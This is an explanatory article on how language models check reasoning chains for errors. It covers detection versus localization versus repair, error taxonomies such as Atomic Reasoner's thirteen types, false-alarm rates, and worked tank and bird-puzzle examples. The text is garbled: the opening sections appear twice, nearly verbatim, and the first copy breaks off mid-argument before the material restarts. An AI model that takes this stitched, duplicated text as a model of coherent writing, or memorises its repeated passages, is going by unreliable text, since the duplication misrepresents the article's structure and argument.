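# How well language models check their own reasoning for premise, logic and unit errors

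## What does it mean for a language model to check its own reasoning?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. These models usually do better on questions with several parts when they write out the intermediate work before the answer. That written work is called a reasoning chain, or chain of thought.

Reasoning chains contain mistakes, and longer chains contain more. If a model has an independent 2% chance of error at each step, a 20-step chain has about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one error. An obvious remedy is to give the finished chain to a model with a new prompt that asks it to find errors, often from a fixed list of error types. This is a checking pass, or a self-check if the same model wrote the chain. Checking passes are appealing because people don't have an answer key in ordinary use, and Hegde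 (2026) points out in *Detection Is Not Enough* that the chain is then often the only evidence about the answer.

Models that write long chains of reasoning also check themselves as they go. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) counted about 19 such checks per chain mid-chain and about six after a first answer. The mid-chain checks often correct a wrong step, whereas earlier studies had found that most checks after a first answer only restate it, whether or not it is correct. A checking pass starts after the chain has ended, in a separate prompt.

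### Steps and premises

A tank holds 240 litres. It drains at 4 litres a minute for 45 minutes, then loses 10% of what is left. How much water remains? A correct chain might run:

1. 4 × 45 = 180, so 180 litres drain out.
2. 240 − 180 = 60, so 60 litres remain.
3. 10% of 60 is 6, and 60 − 6 = 54, so the tank ends with 54 litres.

Each line is a step, though where one step ends and the next begins is partly convention. For *ProcessBench*, a collection of model-written solutions with expert labels, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had another model re-divide the solutions before labelling because the original line breaks were so inconsistent.

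A premise is a statement that a step relies on. Step 2 relies on the 240 litres in the question and the 180 from step 1. Step 3 relies on the 60 from step 2 and the 10% in the question, but doesn't rely directly on step 1. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) defines a step's premises as a set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it, but is no longer enough if any one of them is removed. The paper's notation covers only earlier steps, but facts from the question also serve as premises.

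A checker can't judge a step without its premises. "60 − 6 = 54" is correct arithmetic, but whether it belongs in the solution depends on 60 being the amount left in the tank. *SelfCheck* (Miao, Teh and Rainforth, 2023) therefore tests each step for conditional correctness, meaning whether the step follows if everything it draws on is right. If every step passes and the last one answers the question, the whole chain is right.

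A chain of reasoning can be wrong even when every equation in it is true. Suppose a model takes the 10% off first, calculating 240 − 24 = 216 and then 216 − 180 = 36. Both equations are correct, but the answer is wrong because the question puts the draining first. Hegde tested LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a small, older model, on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, and found that 67.1% of its wrong chains contained no false equation. In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs, and their owner eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The model began by multiplying 16 by 3, which nothing in the question calls for, then made no arithmetic errors and reached $82 instead of $18. It solved only 27.8% of the test questions, so the share could be quite different for a stronger model, but checking the arithmetic with a calculator won't catch this kind of error in any model's reasoning.

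### Detecting, locating and repairing an error

Suppose the tank chain starts with 4 × 45 = 160 and therefore ends at 72 litres. Detection means reporting that the chain contains an error. Localization means also identifying step 1 as the first wrong step. Repair means producing a chain that ends at 54 litres. People use "self-correction" for all three, but a model can be good at one and poor at the next.

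Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, measured the gap between detecting an error and locating it. They took 450 mathematics solutions in which human labellers had approved every step, replaced one step in the middle of each with a plausible but illogical version, and asked three models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini) for the position of the first bad step. The models reported some error in 88–94% of the altered solutions but named the right step in 56–68%.

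Researchers disagree about whether finding errors or fixing them is harder. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, argued that finding them is. The best model they tried, GPT-4, gave the exact location of the mistake (or correctly reported that there was none) in 53% of cases. When they told PaLM 2 where its first mistake was and had it redo the chain from that point, it corrected 44% of its wrong answers on a task about tracking swapped objects, but only 18% on multi-step arithmetic. Hegde argues that fixing errors is harder. In Hegde's experiments, a retry repaired 12.3% of wrong chains, and even with a perfect detector, the same number of retries would have corrected an estimated 66 answers out of 1,319.

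I think the two results conflict less than the headlines suggest.

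## What does it mean for a language model to check its own reasoning?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Such models usually do better on questions with several parts when they write out the intermediate work before the answer. That written work is called a reasoning chain, or chain of thought.

Chains of reasoning contain mistakes, and longer chains contain more. If a model has an independent 2% chance of error at each step, a 20-step chain has about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one error. One remedy is to give the finished chain to a model with a new prompt that asks it to find errors, often from a fixed list of types. This is a checking pass, or a self-check if the same model wrote the chain. Checking is appealing because in ordinary use, people have no answer key, and *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde,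 2026) points out that the chain is then often the only evidence about the answer.

Models that write long chains of reasoning also check themselves as they go. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) counted about 19 such checks per chain mid-chain and about six after a first answer. The mid-chain checks often correct a wrong step, whereas earlier studies found that most checks after a first answer repeat that answer, whether or not it is correct. A checking pass, by contrast, runs in a separate prompt after the chain has ended.

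### Steps and premises

A tank holds 240 litres. It drains at 4 litres a minute for 45 minutes, then loses 10% of what is left. How much water remains? A correct chain might run:

1. 4 × 45 = 180, so 180 litres drain out.
2. 240 − 180 = 60, so 60 litres remain.
3. 10% of 60 is 6, and 60 − 6 = 54, so the tank ends with 54 litres.

Each line is a step, though where one step ends and the next begins is partly convention. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProcessBench*, a collection of model-written solutions with expert labels. The models broke their lines so inconsistently that the researchers had another model re-divide the solutions before labelling began.

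A premise is a statement that a step relies on. Step 2 relies on the 240 litres in the question and the 180 from step 1. Step 3 relies on the 60 from step 2 and the 10% in the question, but not directly on step 1. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) defines a step's premises as a set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it, but is no longer enough if any one of them is removed. The paper's notation covers only earlier steps, but facts from the question also serve as premises.

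Judging a reasoning step requires knowing its premises. The equation 60 − 6 = 54 is always true, but it belongs in the solution only if 60 is the amount left in the tank. *SelfCheck* (Miao, Teh and Rainforth, 2023) therefore tests each step for conditional correctness, meaning whether the step follows if everything it draws on is right. If every step passes and the last one answers the question, the whole chain is right.

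A chain of reasoning can therefore be wrong even when every equation in it is true. Suppose a model takes the 10% off first, calculating 240 − 24 = 216 and then 216 − 180 = 36. The arithmetic is correct, but the answer is wrong because the question puts the draining first. Hegde tested LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an older and small model, on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, and found that 67.1% of its wrong chains contained no false equation. In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs, and their owner eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The model began by multiplying 16 by 3, which nothing in the question calls for, and then made no arithmetic errors on its way to $82. The right answer is $18. The model solved only 27.8% of the test questions, so the share could be quite different for a stronger one, but checking the arithmetic won't catch this kind of error in any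 model's reasoning.

### Detecting, locating and repairing an error

Suppose the tank chain starts with the error 4 × 45 = 160 and therefore ends at 72 litres instead of 54. Detection means reporting that the chain contains an error. Localization means identifying step 1 as the first wrong step. Repair means producing a chain that ends at 54 litres. People call all three "self-correction", but a model can be good at one and poor at another.

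Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, compared how often models detect an error with how often they locate it. They took 450 mathematics solutions in which human labellers had approved every step and replaced one step in the middle of each with a plausible but illogical version. They then asked GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini for the position of the first bad step. The models reported some error in 88–94% of the altered solutions but named the right step in 56–68%.

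Researchers disagree about whether finding errors or fixing them is harder. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) argued that finding them is. The best model they tried, GPT-4, gave the exact location of the mistake (or correctly reported that there was none) in 53% of cases. When they told PaLM 2 where its first mistake was and had it redo the chain from that point, it corrected 44% of its wrong answers on a task about tracking swapped objects, but only 18% on multi-step arithmetic. Hegde considers fixing the harder part. In Hegde's experiments, a retry repaired 12.3% of wrong chains, and even a perfect detector with the same number of retries would have corrected an estimated 66 of 1,319 questions.

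The two results conflict less than they appear to. Tyen and colleagues gave the model the correct location of the error and correct earlier steps to build on. Most of the failed chains in Hegde's study had no correct early steps worth keeping, so a retry was effectively a new attempt at a question the model had just got wrong.

The share of errors a model corrects is the share it detects multiplied by the share of those it repairs. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten agents, which are models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The agents detected 61.43% of their own wrong solutions and repaired 49.36% of those, so they detected and repaired only about three in ten. They could also run tests, which a model can't do when it only rereads its own text.

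### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

Take an imaginary checker that reads 1,000 steps, 50 of them wrong:

| | Checker flags the step | Checker passes the step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step is wrong | 30 (detected errors) | 20 (missed errors) | 50 |
| Step is correct | 95 (false alarms) | 855 (correct passes) | 950 |

The detection rate is the share of wrong steps that the checker flags, here 30 of 50, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct steps that it flags, here 95 of 950, or 10%. Accuracy is the share of all steps that it classifies correctly, here (30 + 855) / 1,000, or 88.5%. A checker that passes every step would have a higher accuracy, 95%, even though it would detect none of the errors.

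Real models can come close to that lazy checker. When Mukherjee and colleagues showed Qwen 2.5 72B whole reasoning chains from GSM8K, it labelled 100% of the steps correctly in chains that had reached the right answer, but only 47% in chains that had gone wrong without an inserted error.

A high detection rate can be just as misleading, since a checker that flags everything scores 100%. In a version of Mittal and Arike's test that asked about one step at a time, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best detection rate, 94.7%, but it also flagged 29.6% of the correct steps. o4-mini detected 92.0% of the errors and flagged only 10.4% of the correct steps, which makes it plainly the better checker. Zheng and colleagues compute accuracy separately on faulty chains (*a*) and correct chains (*b*) and report the harmonic mean, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*). A checker that passes everything scores zero because *a* = 0, and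 one that flags everything scores zero because *b* = 0.

A rate also depends on whether it counts steps or chains. The model o4-mini flagged 10.4% of correct steps, but 40.4% of correct chains when it read them whole.

How far to believe a flag depends on how common errors are. In the table, only 30 of 125 flags (24%) are genuine. For the agents that Luo and colleagues studied, 92.65% of error signals were genuine, although the false-alarm rate was about the same, just under 10%. The published rates imply that roughly two thirds of the agents' first solutions were wrong, compared with 5% of the steps in the table. With so many errors, a pass was unreliable, and only 51.52% of the solutions that passed were correct.

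### Native and accumulated errors

Here is the faulty tank chain in full:

1. 4 × 45 = 160, so 160 litres drain out.
2. 240 − 160 = 80, so 80 litres remain.
3. 10% of 80 is 8, and 80 − 8 = 72, so the tank ends with 72 litres.

Step 1 contains a native error, which is a mistake made in the step itself. Steps 2 and 3 contain accumulated errors, meaning that each follows validly from something wrong. Mukherjee and colleagues introduced the distinction because earlier work mostly discarded everything after the first mistake. In their method, a model first looks for native errors. A program then traces the links from premises to steps and marks as accumulated errors the valid steps that depend on a wrong one.

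A checker's score depends on which errors count. In this chain, a checker that flags only step 1 finds every native error, but only one of the three wrong steps if accumulated errors also count. Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem by asking only for the earliest error, because they consider the correctness of later steps debatable.

Accumulated errors are much harder for models to label. In the GSM8K chains that had gone wrong, GPT-4o, shown the whole chain, correctly labeled 95.75% of correct steps, 48.2% of native errors and 13.2% of accumulated errors. A likely reason is that "240 − 160 = 80" looks right because the subtraction is correct. The low score on accumulated errors may matter less for repair, since correcting step 1 and recalculating fixes them too.

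### Where the errors come from, and who wrote the chain

A natural error is one that a model made while trying to solve the problem, while a planted error is one that researchers inserted. Researchers know exactly what type of error they planted and where. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) therefore put a single hand-verified error into each of its altered reasoning chains, because natural errors were too hard to control.

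The drawback of planted errors is that they are less realistic than natural ones. If step 1 of the correct tank chain is changed to 160 and "240 − 180 = 60" is left below it, a checker can notice the mismatch without multiplying anything. Mittal and Arike left the later steps unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues rewrote them to follow from the error, but planted errors were still easier to detect. With whole GSM8K chains in view, GPT-4o averaged 75.3% on chains with planted errors and 53.8% on chains with natural ones. A detection rate from planted errors is therefore better read as optimistic.

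Planting errors also makes false alarms harder to count, because a checker may flag a real mistake that nobody planted. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) notes that automatic scoring can reliably recognise only whether the checker found or missed the planted error. Samples of natural errors have a different bias. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of their solutions because the experts could not agree on them, so the remaining solutions probably over-represent clear-cut cases.

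Most tests give a model a chain of reasoning that another model or a person wrote, so they provide little direct evidence of how well a model checks its own reasoning. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) isolates the effect of authorship by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier output. Even then, the error in the model's output is usually one that researchers inserted. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) therefore tests artificial errors separately from errors the model made itself.

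### Errors found, or answers improved

Many studies measure whether checking improves final answers, not whether it finds errors. Miao and colleagues, for example, use the results of their checks to weight a vote among several solutions to the same question, then report the accuracy of the winning answer. Better answers are a sensible goal, but Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Self-Verification Abilities of Large Language Models*, call answer accuracy a proxy, because a model can reach the right answer through a faulty step.

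A control run by Tyen and colleagues shows that better answers are only a loose proxy for finding errors. They had PaLM 2 redo chains of reasoning from the true mistake and, for comparison, from a step picked at random. On the swapped-objects task, redoing from a random step corrected 20% of the wrong answers, nearly half the gain from knowing the true location, even though no one had looked for an error. Some random picks will have hit the mistake by luck, especially in short chains. But a second attempt can itself improve answers, and a study that compares answers before and after a check without such a control attributes the whole improvement to the check.

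The proxy also fails in the other direction, when a right answer follows wrong steps. For example, a chain might compute 160, then 80, then jump to the correct answer of 54 litres. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) calls such leaps miracle steps, and found that models could often produce the right answer in these cases without any written reasoning, which suggests that they recalled it. In Zheng and colleagues' collection, experts found faulty steps behind 3.5% of the correct answers on GSM8K and 51.8% on the olympiad-level set Omni-MATH. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports an average of 55% on GSM8K, using three small models and judging their reasoning by a numerical score with a cut-off. The difference in models explains part of the gap between the two GSM8K figures, but probably not most of it, since the two studies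 almost certainly define "faulty" differently.

Models that check reasoning can also rely on the final answer. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) changed one number in the middle of each of 720 correct solutions and left the final answer alone. Three judge models accepted 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered solutions, compared with 93%, 98% and 90% of the originals.

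## Which errors are models told to look for, and what does such a check look like?

If a prompt asks only whether a solution is right, the model can rely on the final answer and check the steps only superficially. Many checking prompts therefore include an error taxonomy, a list of named errors with a definition for each and sometimes a method for finding it. *From Chaos to Order* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces Atomic Reasoner, a prompting system whose checker uses a detailed taxonomy of thirteen error types.

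Atomic Reasoner builds a solution from small steps. Separate prompts have the model choose each step, carry it out and check the result. Premise steps collect or restate facts from the question, reasoning steps propose or test a hypothesis, and an ending step gives the answer. If a line of reasoning finishes or gets stuck, the model can branch off from an earlier step. The same model plays every role, so this is a self-check. Checking can start before the solution is complete, which lets the model correct a misread fact before other steps build on it.

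Each kind of step has its own error types: three for premise steps, six for reasoning steps and four for ending steps.

### Errors in premise steps

A content conflict is an extracted premise that disagrees with the question. Take the tank problem again, and suppose the solution starts by miscopying the 240 litres:

1. The tank holds 420 litres. It drains at 4 litres a minute for 45 minutes, then loses 10% of what is left.
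2. 4 × 45 = 180 and 420 − 180 = 240, so 240 litres remain.
3. 10% of 240 is 24, so the tank ends with 216 litres.

Steps 2 and 3 are valid, so rereading them won't reveal the mistake. The check for this type compares the extracted premises with the original question to find any mismatch. It is probably the easiest of the thirteen checks, since it needs no mathematics. But it works best on facts that the model wrote down. If step 1 had left out the 10% loss, nothing in it would contradict the question, and none of the three types for premise steps clearly covers an omission.

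A logical contradiction, in its plain sense, is a pair of statements that can't both be true:

1. 4 × 45 = 180, so 180 litres drain out.
2. 240 − 180 = 60, so 60 litres remain.
3. The draining has emptied the tank, so there is nothing left to lose and the answer is 0 litres.

In this longer check, the model goes through the steps in order, compares each step's assumptions and conclusions with its premises, and looks for gaps. Where the reasoning branches ("if the house is red..."), it examines each branch separately.

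Liu and colleagues define the error more broadly than its name suggests, because they also include a step that merely fails to follow from earlier ones. For example, step 3 might read "180 litres drained in 45 minutes, so the 10% loss takes 4.5 minutes". That follows from nothing in the problem, but it doesn't contradict anything either. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), which examines how models diagnose faults in cloud computing systems, lists the two failures separately. A model makes an invalid inference if it sees one failed login request on one machine and concludes that the whole service is down. An explicit contradiction requires two sentences that directly conflict.

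*Beyond Correctness* (2026), a benchmark of how models behave in their final responses, is stricter still. It counts a contradiction only when two specific passages conflict about the same quantity, under the same conditions and at the same time, and the model has withdrawn neither. The time condition matters in the tank problem, where a careless checker could flag a contradiction because the tank contains 240 litres in one line and 60 in the next. The strict definition also makes a flag easy to verify, because a reader can compare the two passages, whereas a complaint that a step "doesn't follow" takes more judgement to confirm.

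An expression inconsistency is a symbol, unit, value or equation that changes between steps without justification:

1. The tank drains at 4 litres a minute for 45 minutes, which is 0.75 hours.
2. 4 × 0.75 = 3, so 3 litres drain out and 237 remain.
3. 10% of 237 is 23.7, so the tank ends with 213.3 litres.

The conversion to hours and every calculation are correct, but the rate is wrongly left in litres per minute. To find this type of error, the model compares expressions in neighbouring steps, verifies each substitution or transformation, and checks that symbols, units and values stay the same throughout. Symbols can also be used inconsistently. For example, a solution might define *V* as the 240 litres at the start, correctly find that 60 litres remain, and then calculate the final loss as 10% of *V*, which is 24 litres instead of 6.

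The last two types appear only in the list for premise steps, which is odd because models do most of their rewriting and concluding in reasoning steps. If the checker applied the lists strictly, there would be no dedicated error type for a unit that changed halfway through a calculation.

### Errors in reasoning and ending steps

The other ten types are as follows, each with a corrupted line from the tank problem.

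| Step | Error type | What the model has to do | Corrupted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Calculation error | Recheck each calculation and whether results carry over correctly | "4 × 45 = 160" |
| Reasoning | Common sense error | Compare claims with basic knowledge, such as which number is larger | "180 is more than 240, so the tank runs dry." |
| Reasoning | Recapitulation error | Look for needless repetition | "60 litres remain. So there are still 60 litres in the tank." |
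| Reasoning | Ignoring of premises | Go through every constraint in the premises | "60 litres remain, so the answer is 60." |
| Reasoning | Misusing of premises | Compare each statement with the premises | "The tank keeps 10% of the 60 litres, which is 6 litres." |
| Reasoning | Conclusion error | Trace each conclusion back to the steps and premises behind it | "10% of 60 is 6, so the tank ends with 66 litres." |
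| Ending | Result omission | Make sure the ending states every result that the question needs | "Subtracting the 10% loss gives the answer." |
| Ending | Results inconsistency | Compare the results that appear in different places | "The tank ends with 54 litres. Final answer: 60 litres." |
| Ending | Judgment error | Make sure the final judgment fits the reasoning before it | "54 litres remain, so the tank is empty." |
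| Ending | Sorting error | Compare the final order with the order worked out earlier | "From largest to smallest: 240, 54, 60." |

Several of these methods do little more than restate the error's definition as an instruction. The model is told to find repetition by looking for repetition, and calculation errors by checking the calculation. This directs the model to the right place, but if it has just written 4 × 45 = 160, it gets no new way to test that result.

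### The checker prompt

Under the prompt, the model must review a multi-step reasoning process for "six potential error types". For each type, it must either identify errors or confirm that there are none, and give detailed reasons either way. If it finds an error, it must explain the problem and suggest a correction. It ends with a summary of the result and any changes to make.

The paper prints the prompt's entry for only one error type, logical contradictions, so anyone rebuilding the checker would have to guess at the rest. That entry lists four suggested methods: verify the steps one at a time, compare each with its premises, examine every conditional branch, and look for causal errors or gaps. The number six matches the list for reasoning steps, but that list doesn't include logical contradictions, so the prompt and the taxonomy aren't quite consistent.

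A larger problem is that the printed prompt ends with a slot for the reasoning but has none for the question, although the prompts for choosing and carrying out actions both do. The checker is supposed to find content conflicts by comparing each premise with its source, and it can't do that unless the reasoning includes a faithful copy of the question. Without that copy, it would have no basis for flagging "420 litres" in the corrupted tank solution.

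### How other lists divide the same errors

*Learning to Check* (2024) uses only three error types, all for school mathematics. The checker first checks whether a step's goal makes sense, then whether its formula fits the facts, and finally whether the calculation is right. This order saves work because it avoids verifying the arithmetic of a formula that is already wrong. The checker tests the calculation by reversing the operation. For example, if 12 × 2 = 24, then 24 / 2 should be 12. It stops at the first wrong step.

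The prompt contains a worked example. Maila has a 120-page book. She read 12 pages yesterday and twice as many today, and tomorrow she wants to read half of what remains. The faulty solution subtracts only today's 24 pages, which leaves 96 pages instead of 84. Finding the remaining pages is a sensible goal, but the formula leaves out yesterday's reading, so the checker stops before checking the subtraction.

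GPT-4 wrote these checks as training material for smaller models. The researchers gave it the reference answer and told it that the solution was wrong, so its performance is weak evidence of how well a model checks without that help. It still failed to locate the error in two of the 50 checks that the researchers read, and in another five it found the right step but analysed it imprecisely.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-BEN*, used error types to sort results. Human annotators labelled the first error in model-written solutions to science and logic problems, choosing from five categories:

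- Knowledge-based errors bring in false outside knowledge.
- Factual errors contradict the question. For example, the question puts John in New York, and a step says he is known to live in London.
- Computational errors are miscalculations.
- Logical errors are conclusions that the available information doesn't support.
- "Others" covers the rest.

The models that Sun and colleagues tested never saw these categories. Their prompt asked only for the position of the earliest error.

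The most common type of error depended heavily on the subject. Computational errors made up 46.5% of the errors in chemistry, knowledge-based errors made up 43.5% in biology, and logical errors made up 81–95% in the five logic collections. Checkers for chemistry and logic puzzles therefore need different lists of errors to look for. For the puzzles, "logical error" is also too broad to be very useful, because it covers most errors.

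In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had o3-mini audit the reasoning of other models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. The first prompt has o3-mini split the reasoning into single statements and label each as a fact, an inference, a rule or an organisational remark, without judging it. The next prompt has it compare each statement with the question and all earlier statements, looking for five types of error: misreading, ignored evidence, wrong conclusion, unsupported conclusion and internal contradiction.

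This prompt has more safeguards against false alarms than the printed part of the Atomic Reasoner prompt. The model must cite specific text for every flaw, and for a misreading it must quote both the claim and the passage that the claim gets wrong. Complementary claims, such as two causes that both contribute, don't count as contradictions. For number puzzles, Gai and colleagues use a separate list of six error types, including arithmetic errors. For these puzzles, an ordinary program tests the final expression before any model reads the chain, and a last prompt instructs a model to dismiss false alarms, for instance where a later statement has already corrected the mistake.

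In *NeuReasoner*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to find faulty steps, in order to train small detectors on a model's internal activity. Their prompt lists five types of error: calculation errors, domain violations (such as dividing by zero), non-sequiturs, hallucinated values or constraints, and dropped cases (such as assuming without proof that *x* is positive). GPT-5 returns the first faulty sentence, its error type and a short explanation. It must focus only on whether a statement is false, which fits badly with looking for non-sequiturs, because a non-sequitur can contain only true statements, as in "The tank holds 240 litres, so 7 is a prime number."

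The next table classifies the same faults in the tank problem using each list's definitions. Where no definition fits exactly, it gives the closest one.

| Fault | Liu and colleagues | *Learning to Check* | Sun and colleagues | Gai and colleagues, multiple-choice list | Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity copied as 420 litres | Content conflict | Formula | Factual | Misreading | Hallucination |
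| 60 litres remain, then the tank is empty | Logical contradiction | None | Logical | Internal contradiction | Non-sequitur |
| 4 litres a minute × 0.75 hours | Expression inconsistency | Formula | Logical or computational | Wrong conclusion | Calculation or non-sequitur |
| 4 × 45 = 160 | Calculation | Calculation | Computational | None | Calculation |
| 10% loss left out | Ignoring of premises | None | Logical | Ignored evidence | Non-sequitur |
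| "60 litres remain" stated twice | Recapitulation | None in practice | None | None | None (separate prompt) |

Only Atomic Reasoner has a type for symbols and units. The prompt by Gai and colleagues comes closest, but it mentions equivocation, where a term changes meaning partway through an argument, only as an example of invalid inference. The other lists group unit errors under formulas, calculations or logic, so their labels can't be used to measure how often a checker catches unit errors.

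Any check that examines written steps one at a time will struggle to catch the missing 10% loss. If a solution stops after "240 − 180 = 60", each step has a sensible goal, a correct formula and a correct result, so it passes all three questions in *Learning to Check* even though the solution leaves out a step.

The label "calculation error" doesn't always mean the same thing. In one experiment in *Learning to Check*, a trained 13-billion-parameter checker correctly detected 541 wrong solutions, which a table divides into 329 formula errors, 131 goal errors and 81 calculation errors. The accompanying text calls the largest group calculation errors, but then explains that they come from misunderstanding the problem and building the wrong expression. Someone who read only the text would conclude that 61% of the errors were arithmetic, rather than the 15% shown in the table.

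### Overlapping types and faults of style

Content conflict and misuse of premises describe the same mistake in different places. If a premise step says that the tank holds 420 litres, that is a content conflict. If the premise step is correct and a later step calculates 420 − 180, that is a misuse of premises. The distinction can help with repair, because a wrong premise may affect every later step, while an error in step 5 leaves the first four intact. But it mostly makes detection harder to measure, because scoring that requires the exact label would count a miss when a checker spots the 420 but picks the other label.

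The error types that concern the end of a solution overlap even more. "The tank ends with 54 litres. Final answer: 60 litres" is a results inconsistency, but it also fits the definitions of a judgment error, a conclusion error and a logical contradiction.

Overlap between error types can also distort counts. Gai and colleagues define a wrong conclusion in their main text as a final answer that contradicts the model's own reasoning, but in the monitor's prompt as any conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence. On law-school admission questions, they report an average of 2.43 wrong conclusions per solution when the model had settled on its answer early. A solution has only one final answer, so the monitor evidently applied the broader definition. That definition makes it less surprising that wrong conclusions were the most common error type on all four of their benchmarks.

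The same researchers tried DeepSeek-R1 as a second monitor. On a set of commonsense questions, it agreed with o3-mini about whether a solution contained any flaw in 83.8% of cases. Chance could account for much of this agreement, because o3-mini found no flaw in most of these solutions, and two monitors that rarely flag anything will often agree. The figure also doesn't measure whether they chose the same type of flaw.

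Repetition is a different sort of problem, because a repetitive solution can be correct. A checker that flags "60 litres remain, so there are still 60 litres in the tank" is following the Atomic Reasoner list, but in a test of correctness that flag is a false alarm. The system's prompt for choosing actions also recommends retrieving, restating and summarizing premises when the reasoning gets complicated. Only the word "unnecessarily" in the definition of a recapitulation error separates it from this recommended behaviour, so the model has to decide which restatements are necessary.

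Other researchers don't count repetition as an error. *Learning to Check* at first describes redundant steps as incorrect, but a footnote adds that in practice they pass unless they contain a logical error. Dong and colleagues tell the model to ignore inefficient or circular steps when it looks for errors, and use a separate prompt to check for stagnation. That prompt applies only when the reasoning has made no progress for at least three consecutive paragraphs or steps, for example by rewriting one equation in different forms or switching back and forth between two approaches. Keeping repetition separate from errors seems better, because going in circles wastes time and may signal trouble but isn't evidence that any particular step is wrong.

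Severity ratings also keep trivial faults from counting as much as serious ones. Gai and colleagues rate each flaw as critical, major or minor, depending mainly on whether it could change the answer. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* uses a five-point scale based on how many of the model's hypotheses the failure affects. The printed parts of the Atomic Reasoner checker have no severity scale, so a repeated sentence and a misread number count equally.

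### Seven birds and three houses

Liu and colleagues print two complete transcripts from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. In one of them the checker catches an error. The puzzle describes seven birds on a branch and asks which is second from the right. The clues are:

- The blue jay is leftmost.
- The owl is third from the left, and the cardinal is fourth.
- The raven is third from the right.
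- The hummingbird is somewhere to the left of the quail.
- The robin is somewhere to the left of the cardinal.

Atomic Reasoner's premise step lists the clues correctly. The model then proposes two arrangements and wrongly treats both as satisfying every clue. The first does not, because it puts the robin seventh and the cardinal fourth, and a verification step rejects it. The second passes and is the correct order: blue jay, robin, owl, cardinal, raven, hummingbird, quail. The model then gives the raven's position as second from the right, although it has just placed the raven fifth of seven and confirmed the clue that puts it third from the right.

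The checker lists the birds again from right to left, finds that the second is the hummingbird, and reports an error. The revised step repeats the whole verification and correctly changes the answer to the hummingbird.

The checker catches a real error, but this is weak evidence for the list of thirteen error types. The raven sentence fits at least four of them: it misuses a premise, doesn't follow from the arrangement, departs abruptly from the earlier reasoning, and gets the order wrong. The checker mentions none of these types. It follows a five-part recipe for questions about position, which begins by re-sorting the sequence and then defines "second from the right". Its description of right to left as "largest to smallest" makes no sense for birds and suggests a template for ordering problems in general. The recipe is much more specific than the published method for sorting errors. Because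 this puzzle depends on counting from the correct end, the recipe comes close to giving the model a method for solving it.

The other transcript covers a grid puzzle. Peter, Eric and Arnold live in houses 1, 2 and 3, and each has a different favourite book genre, lunch and smoothie. According to one clue, the mystery reader lives somewhere to the left of the person who likes cherry smoothies. According to another, the person who likes the desert smoothie lives in house 3, which is Arnold's house.

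In its failed first attempt, the model decides that Arnold likes cherry smoothies, notes that the desert smoothie belongs to house 3, and concludes that Arnold therefore can't like that one. Its answer gives watermelon smoothies to both Peter and Eric, although each person has a different smoothie. The prompt that decides where to backtrack detects that Arnold's cherry smoothie contradicts the clues, and it sends the model back to try again.

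On the second attempt, the model correctly works out that Peter reads mysteries and Eric likes the cherry smoothie. It then lists three hypotheses to verify, including that Peter reads mysteries and that Peter likes the cherry smoothie. These two can't both be true, because Peter would have to live to the left of himself. The cherry hypothesis also contradicts the model's earlier conclusion about Eric.

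In the verification step, the model checks all seven clues and passes each one. But the assignment it checks differs from the one in its hypotheses, because it gives the cherry smoothie back to Eric. It still calls all the hypotheses valid and consistent. The final answer also gives Eric the cherry smoothie and matches the solution in every cell, so it scores 100%. GPT-4o-mini's direct answer to the same puzzle scored 75%.

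This transcript contains no checker step, so it doesn't show a checker missing an error. It does show that a model can approve each condition on a list and still overlook a contradiction in the text it is meant to be verifying, and that the score can't register such a failure. Peter's and Eric's claims to the cherry smoothie would count as a contradiction under the strict definition in *Beyond Correctness*, but that definition applies only to the final response, which contains no contradiction.

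### What the evaluation measured

Liu and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o-mini and GLM-4-FlashX on five benchmarks. To save money, they used about 100 questions from each, ran every test three times and averaged the scores. They capped the reasoning at 12 rounds. The table compares the full system with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, with scores in percentages.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini, step by step | GPT-4o-mini, Atomic Reasoner | GLM-4-FlashX, step by step | GLM-4-FlashX, Atomic Reasoner |
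|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 7.3 | 13.3 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 76.8 | 79.1 | 52.9 | 52.9 |
| TheoremQA (applying theorems) | 54.9 | 59.6 | 33.4 | 33.9 |
| ZebraGrid (grid puzzles) | 52.3 | 58.7 | 28.9 | 44.3 |
| BBH (multiple-choice logic) | 65.0 | 78.8 | 45.1 | 52.0 |

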